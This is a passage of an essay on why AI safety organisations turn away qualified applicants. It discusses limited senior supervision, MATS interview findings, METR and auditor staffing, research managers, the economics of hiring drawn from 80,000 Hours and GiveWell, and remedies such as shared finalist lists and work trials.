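| Explanation | What employers or researchers would see |
|---|---|
| Real shortage | Pay for the post rises faster than pay elsewhere, and suitable people are still hard to find |
| Pay too low | A higher offer attracts people who clear the same bar |
| Bar too high | People just below the bar do well enough in the job to be worth their cost |
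| Narrow networks | Assessors who can't see names or past employers pass more outsiders, who then do well in the job |
| Recruiters' incentives | People with nothing to gain from the answer find far fewer hard-to-fill posts |

Employers could test their hiring bar most directly by giving paid trials to some people they would normally reject, but one small organisation couldn't learn much this way. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in performance between people just above and just below the bar requires about 63 people in each group. A dozen employers that each tried out two people a year from below the bar and pooled their results would need nearly three years to reach that number.

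## If there are good runners-up, why are they not hired too?

An employer may turn away people it expects to do the job well, because someone has to train new staff, give them suitable problems and check their work. Suppose a research team has two senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors, so it has six places. If 40 applicants clear the hiring bar, the team turns away 34 of them, and if 100 clear it, the team turns away 94.

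Suppose the 40 contenders would finish an average of 10 projects each in two years, with an SD of 2, the team's assessments have a validity of 0.5, and the hiring bar is 6 projects. On average, the contender ranked seventh would finish only about 0.1 projects fewer than the one ranked sixth, so the team loses almost nothing by choosing one over the other. But because it can't hire both, it misses out on about 5 projects above the bar.

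A 41st contender would hardly help, since she would probably rank below sixth. A third supervisor would open three more places, which the people ranked seventh to ninth could fill. If the team had only four contenders for its six places, another contender would help, but a third supervisor would add little. The table shows what each addition is worth above the hiring bar, before subtracting the new supervisor's pay and any research she gives up.

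| | 4 contenders for 6 places | 40 contenders for 6 places |
|---|---|---|
| One more contender | 4 projects | less than 0.1 projects |
| One more supervisor, with room for three juniors | nothing | about 15 projects |

An organisation can therefore have too few supervisors and too many junior applicants at the same time. It might have four contenders for its senior posts and forty for its junior ones, in which case its leader could truthfully complain about a lack of people while rejecting dozens of good applicants.

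### What employers told MATS

Interviews that MATS held in late 2025 suggest that many technical organisations are in this position. The 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders described many talented juniors entering the field and too few senior researchers to supervise them. Even when an organisation had enough money, each senior researcher could supervise only a few juniors well. Organisations therefore wanted people who could choose their own research direction and contribute straight away.

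A bad hire is also a bigger risk for an employer with no spare capacity for supervision. These employers most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they knew, and gave these more weight than credentials, interviews or even publications. A runner-up who has never worked with anyone in the field may therefore lose to a weaker candidate who has.

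Some larger organisations had enough senior staff to grow, but internal limits on headcount prevented it. AI companies also have jobs building safety measures into their products, but they fill these mostly with their own engineers, who already know the company's systems. Coming a close second for a research post there doesn't help much in getting one of these jobs.

Interviewees thought AI tools were making experienced staff more valuable. Senior engineers notice and correct badly designed AI-generated code, while junior engineers often accept it, and someone has to rewrite it later. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. Senior researchers could also become less willing to supervise juniors, because supervising takes time they could spend directing AI agents. A researcher who is able to supervise three people might choose to supervise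 only one.

MATS describes this as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and it interviewed fewer people in governance than in technical work. It doesn't say how many suitable candidates each organisation had turned away. A reader asked whether the predictions in MATS's 2024 report on the same subject had come true. The interviewer replied that MATS hadn't formally checked, but that the predictions seemed to have been right in direction.

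### Evidence from the second half of 2026

Beth Barnes, who founded METR, said in the summer of 2026 that METR could raise the money it needed and would ideally be many times larger, but that a lack of people held it back. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article, says METR has 35 staff and advertises salaries of up to $503,000. METR has therefore already tried high pay, the usual remedy for a shortage. Barnes's remarks don't show whether METR has too few strong candidates or too few staff to train them.

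New laws could increase demand for the same small group of people. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that there are too few skilled people to staff the independent auditors that some American lawmakers want. A Massachusetts bill would require yearly audits of AI companies' compliance with their safety practices, and independent evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. Training auditors may take longer than many people realise. A director at a nonprofit that designs audit standards thought a concerted effort could solve the problem. Two members of Congress were drafting a bill to have the government do some of the auditing until there were enough auditors.

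Meanwhile, the supply of trained juniors is growing. MATS held its first autumn fellowship from September to December 2026, as it moved to three cohorts a year. A few new programmes recruit senior people instead. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory of ways into the field, lists the Anthropic Residency and M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. Graduates of these programmes could eventually supervise others, though they may first need time to learn the field.

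Limited supervision isn't always the reason runners-up are turned away. Some fellowships have reportedly accepted fewer people than they had room for, despite heavy competition for places. Either their organisers couldn't find enough good applicants, or they set the bar too high.

### Making supervisors' time go further

The number of juniors a supervisor can take depends on what she has to do for them. In winter 2023–24, MATS had 63 fellows and 20 mentors, or about three fellows per mentor. MATS's *Summer 2026* gives 120 fellows and 100 mentors, or 1.2 fellows per mentor. The number of mentors grew fivefold while the number of fellows didn't quite double, so doubling the number of mentors may not double the number of places. This doesn't necessarily mean that each mentor does less supervising than before, because mentors who work in groups may share fellows.

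MATS also employs research managers, who track fellows' progress and help them when they get stuck. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, fellows could expect at least one hour a week with their mentor and further support from the research managers.

Suppose each senior researcher in the team of two has 12 hours a week for supervision, and each junior needs four. Each senior researcher can supervise three juniors, so the team has six places. If a research manager did half of that supervision, each senior researcher could supervise six juniors, and the team would have 12 places without adding a senior researcher. The research manager would spend 24 hours a week with the 12 juniors.

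Research managers are hard to find too. They need management experience, good interpersonal skills and some familiarity with AI safety research, and people drawn to the field usually want to do research themselves. But 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) notes that a great research manager often needn't be a great researcher. So someone who narrowly misses a research post might do more good by managing other people's research, if she has the experience.

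The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which works to prevent suffering on an enormous scale, relies on this kind of support even more. According to its summer 2026 job advert, *Open Position*, CLR's research affiliates have no line manager, and the research manager is their main source of regular support. This arrangement requires people who can largely direct their own work, and employers already compete for them.

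### The value of past hires and the next hire

The effective altruism organisations that 80,000 Hours surveyed in 2017 and 2018 hired slowly and turned away applicants who seemed qualified, even though their leaders valued staff highly. The median leader said they would give up several hundred thousand dollars in donations to keep a recent junior hire, and millions to keep a senior one.

80,000 Hours explained that the leaders were valuing people they had already found, trained and come to trust. The next hire might not work out, and the organisation would have to pay for the search and training either way.

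In an invented example, an organisation makes ten hires. Six work out, and each is worth $500,000 to it after pay. Two break even, and two lose it $150,000 each through wasted management time and harm to the team. The ten hires are worth $2.7 million in total, or an average of $270,000 each. If finding and training each hire also takes up senior time worth $80,000, the organisation can expect the next hire to be worth $190,000. A leader thinking of one of the six successful hires would still be right to say $500,000.

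In *We can't (simply) buy capacity* (2013), the charity evaluator GiveWell explained that it had the money to hire more people, but that hiring took up senior staff's time immediately in return for an uncertain gain later. Some of its outstanding hires had looked borderline on their CVs and in interviews, while some apparent stars had turned out to be a poor fit. Finding someone and having them start work could take 6 to 12 months or more. Some hires and trial hires had taken more time to train and manage than they saved, though the successful ones were eventually worth many times the effort put into them.

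GiveWell found it much easier to buy bookkeeping and simple web development, because it could define the work clearly and recognise relevant experience on a CV. It sometimes had no suitable research work to give a newcomer. Such an employer might be able to hire the runner-up for an accounting job immediately but have no useful work for the runner-up for a research job.

80,000 Hours added that growing quickly can cause confusion and conflict, so small organisations may limit how many people they hire. For example, a team of 20 that limits its growth to a quarter in a year can hire five people. It would gain a lot from a better person in any of those five places, but it won't hire a sixth until the next year.

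The explanation drew several objections in the comments. One reader, who had recruited for a different kind of organisation, argued that it made the survey figures a bad guide for choosing between one of these jobs and a high-paid career that would let them donate. A new hire takes up senior staff's time, which a donor doesn't. If a hire would produce $1 million of value, but the senior staff could have used that time to produce $950,000 in some other way, hiring her adds only $50,000.

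80,000 Hours agreed that the figures left out the time spent on hiring, which it estimated at roughly a month for a senior person. If that month is worth five months of a junior's time, hiring a junior who stays for three years is worth 5/36, or about 14%, less. 80,000 Hours thought the leaders had already subtracted the time needed to manage the person later. The commenter doubted this, because leaders he had pressed on their figures had tended to back down or add caveats.

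The 14% also leaves out hires who fail. In the invented example, failures lower the average value of a hire by $230,000, nearly three times as much as search and training. 80,000 Hours accepted that its question had probably been a mistake, since readers didn't realise how different the two values were.

Other commenters thought "talent-constrained" was a misleading name for organisations that couldn't use the talent already available. One suggested that people should start more organisations if the existing ones couldn't grow fast enough. 80,000 Hours replied that capacity was sometimes the main problem, but that in other cases the top candidate was much better than the second. New organisations would also need leaders and managers, some of whom would come from existing ones.

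### Sharing finalists

A runner-up whom one employer can't hire might suit another. High Impact Professionals, which helps experienced people move into work that does a lot of good, gives employers a link to send to finalists they reject. Employers only have to add a line to their rejection emails, and finalists who are interested add themselves to a directory that other employers can search. By 2025 it contained more than 200 finalists from over 40 organisations.

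High Impact Professionals hadn't heard of anyone getting a job through this feature. Most of the finalists had joined only that year, and news of a hire can take months or years to reach the organization, so the feature may have worked better than that suggests. But a simple calculation also gives a reason to expect few hires.

Suppose two employers each have 300 applicants, the two pools are equally good, and both employers assess applicants with a validity of 0.5. The first employer's runner-up is expected to be 1.28 SDs better than the average applicant. If the jobs were identical, she would look about as good as the second employer's own runner-up. If quality in the two jobs had a correlation of 0.7, her expected advantage would fall to 0.9 SDs. She would still deserve an interview, but about ten of the second employer's own applicants would look better.

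Sharing is therefore most useful between employers with very similar jobs, or for an employer with few contenders of its own. It can't help much if every employer already has more good juniors than it can supervise.

### Joint recruitment

Employers could also recruit together, which would save applicants time. In the earlier example of ten employers, 1,200 people sent 5,000 applications. At four hours each, the applications took 20,000 hours, while one shared application per person would take 4,800. MATS already does something similar for fellowships, since one initial application gives people access to mentors from many organisations.

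The US government used to run a larger version, the Presidential Management Fellowship. Graduates from any field took a single national assessment of skills such as writing and analysing problems, and those who passed could seek a two-year paid post at any federal agency. AI safety's many employers have different needs, so they would have to agree on what to test.

### References and work trials

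Some of the people MATS interviewed wanted fellows to leave with a standard evaluation from their mentor, covering things like research taste, speed and independence. They found ordinary academic references useless because "every professor says their students are brilliant". An evaluation from a mentor known to be a tough judge could make a runner-up much less risky to hire, and it would take little time to fill in.

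The form alone wouldn't make the judgements reliable, because MATS mentors' existing ratings agree only weakly with other reviewers' grades. Employers would also need to know how each mentor rated earlier fellows and how those fellows turned out. References also don't help runners-up who never got a mentor.

Other interviewees suggested four-week work trials, which would let an organisation assess four or five times as many people as a full fellowship does, though participants would produce less research. But some organisations found even three months too short to tell whether a researcher is independent or does well only under close supervision. A short trial may therefore show whether someone works well with the team but not whether they can work independently, which is the quality employers most want.

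Trials also take up supervisors' time. Suppose an employer gives all eight contenders a paid four-week trial, with three hours of senior staff time a week for each, and this raises validity from 0.5 to 0.7. The person it hires would be 0.28 SDs better on average. If an SD is 48% of average output, that is a little over three months of extra work in two years. The trials would take 96 hours of senior staff time and 32 weeks of pay. They would be worth the money only if the eight did useful work during the trials or the person hired stayed much longer than two years. Trying out only the top two or three would take much less time and money.

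A fellowship can serve as a longer trial that someone else pays for. A summer 2026 place at MATS cost at least $27,000, and some fellows could stay for another six months or more. About 80% of MATS alumni now work in AI safety or security, though many of them might have found such work without MATS. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond.

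Temporary jobs could also give runners-up a chance. A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which pays for AI safety work, hires temporary grantmakers who may not have six years of experience in the field. The commenter had sometimes been one.

Short contracts are harder to use for work that depends on knowing an organisation well. *AI safety should hire more freelancers for generalist work* acknowledges that vetting a freelancer as thoroughly as a permanent employee isn't worthwhile for a short project, even though poor work can still do a lot of damage. Someone has to notice the problem and find a replacement, and in a small organisation that is likely to be one of the senior staff who had no time to supervise a runner-up.
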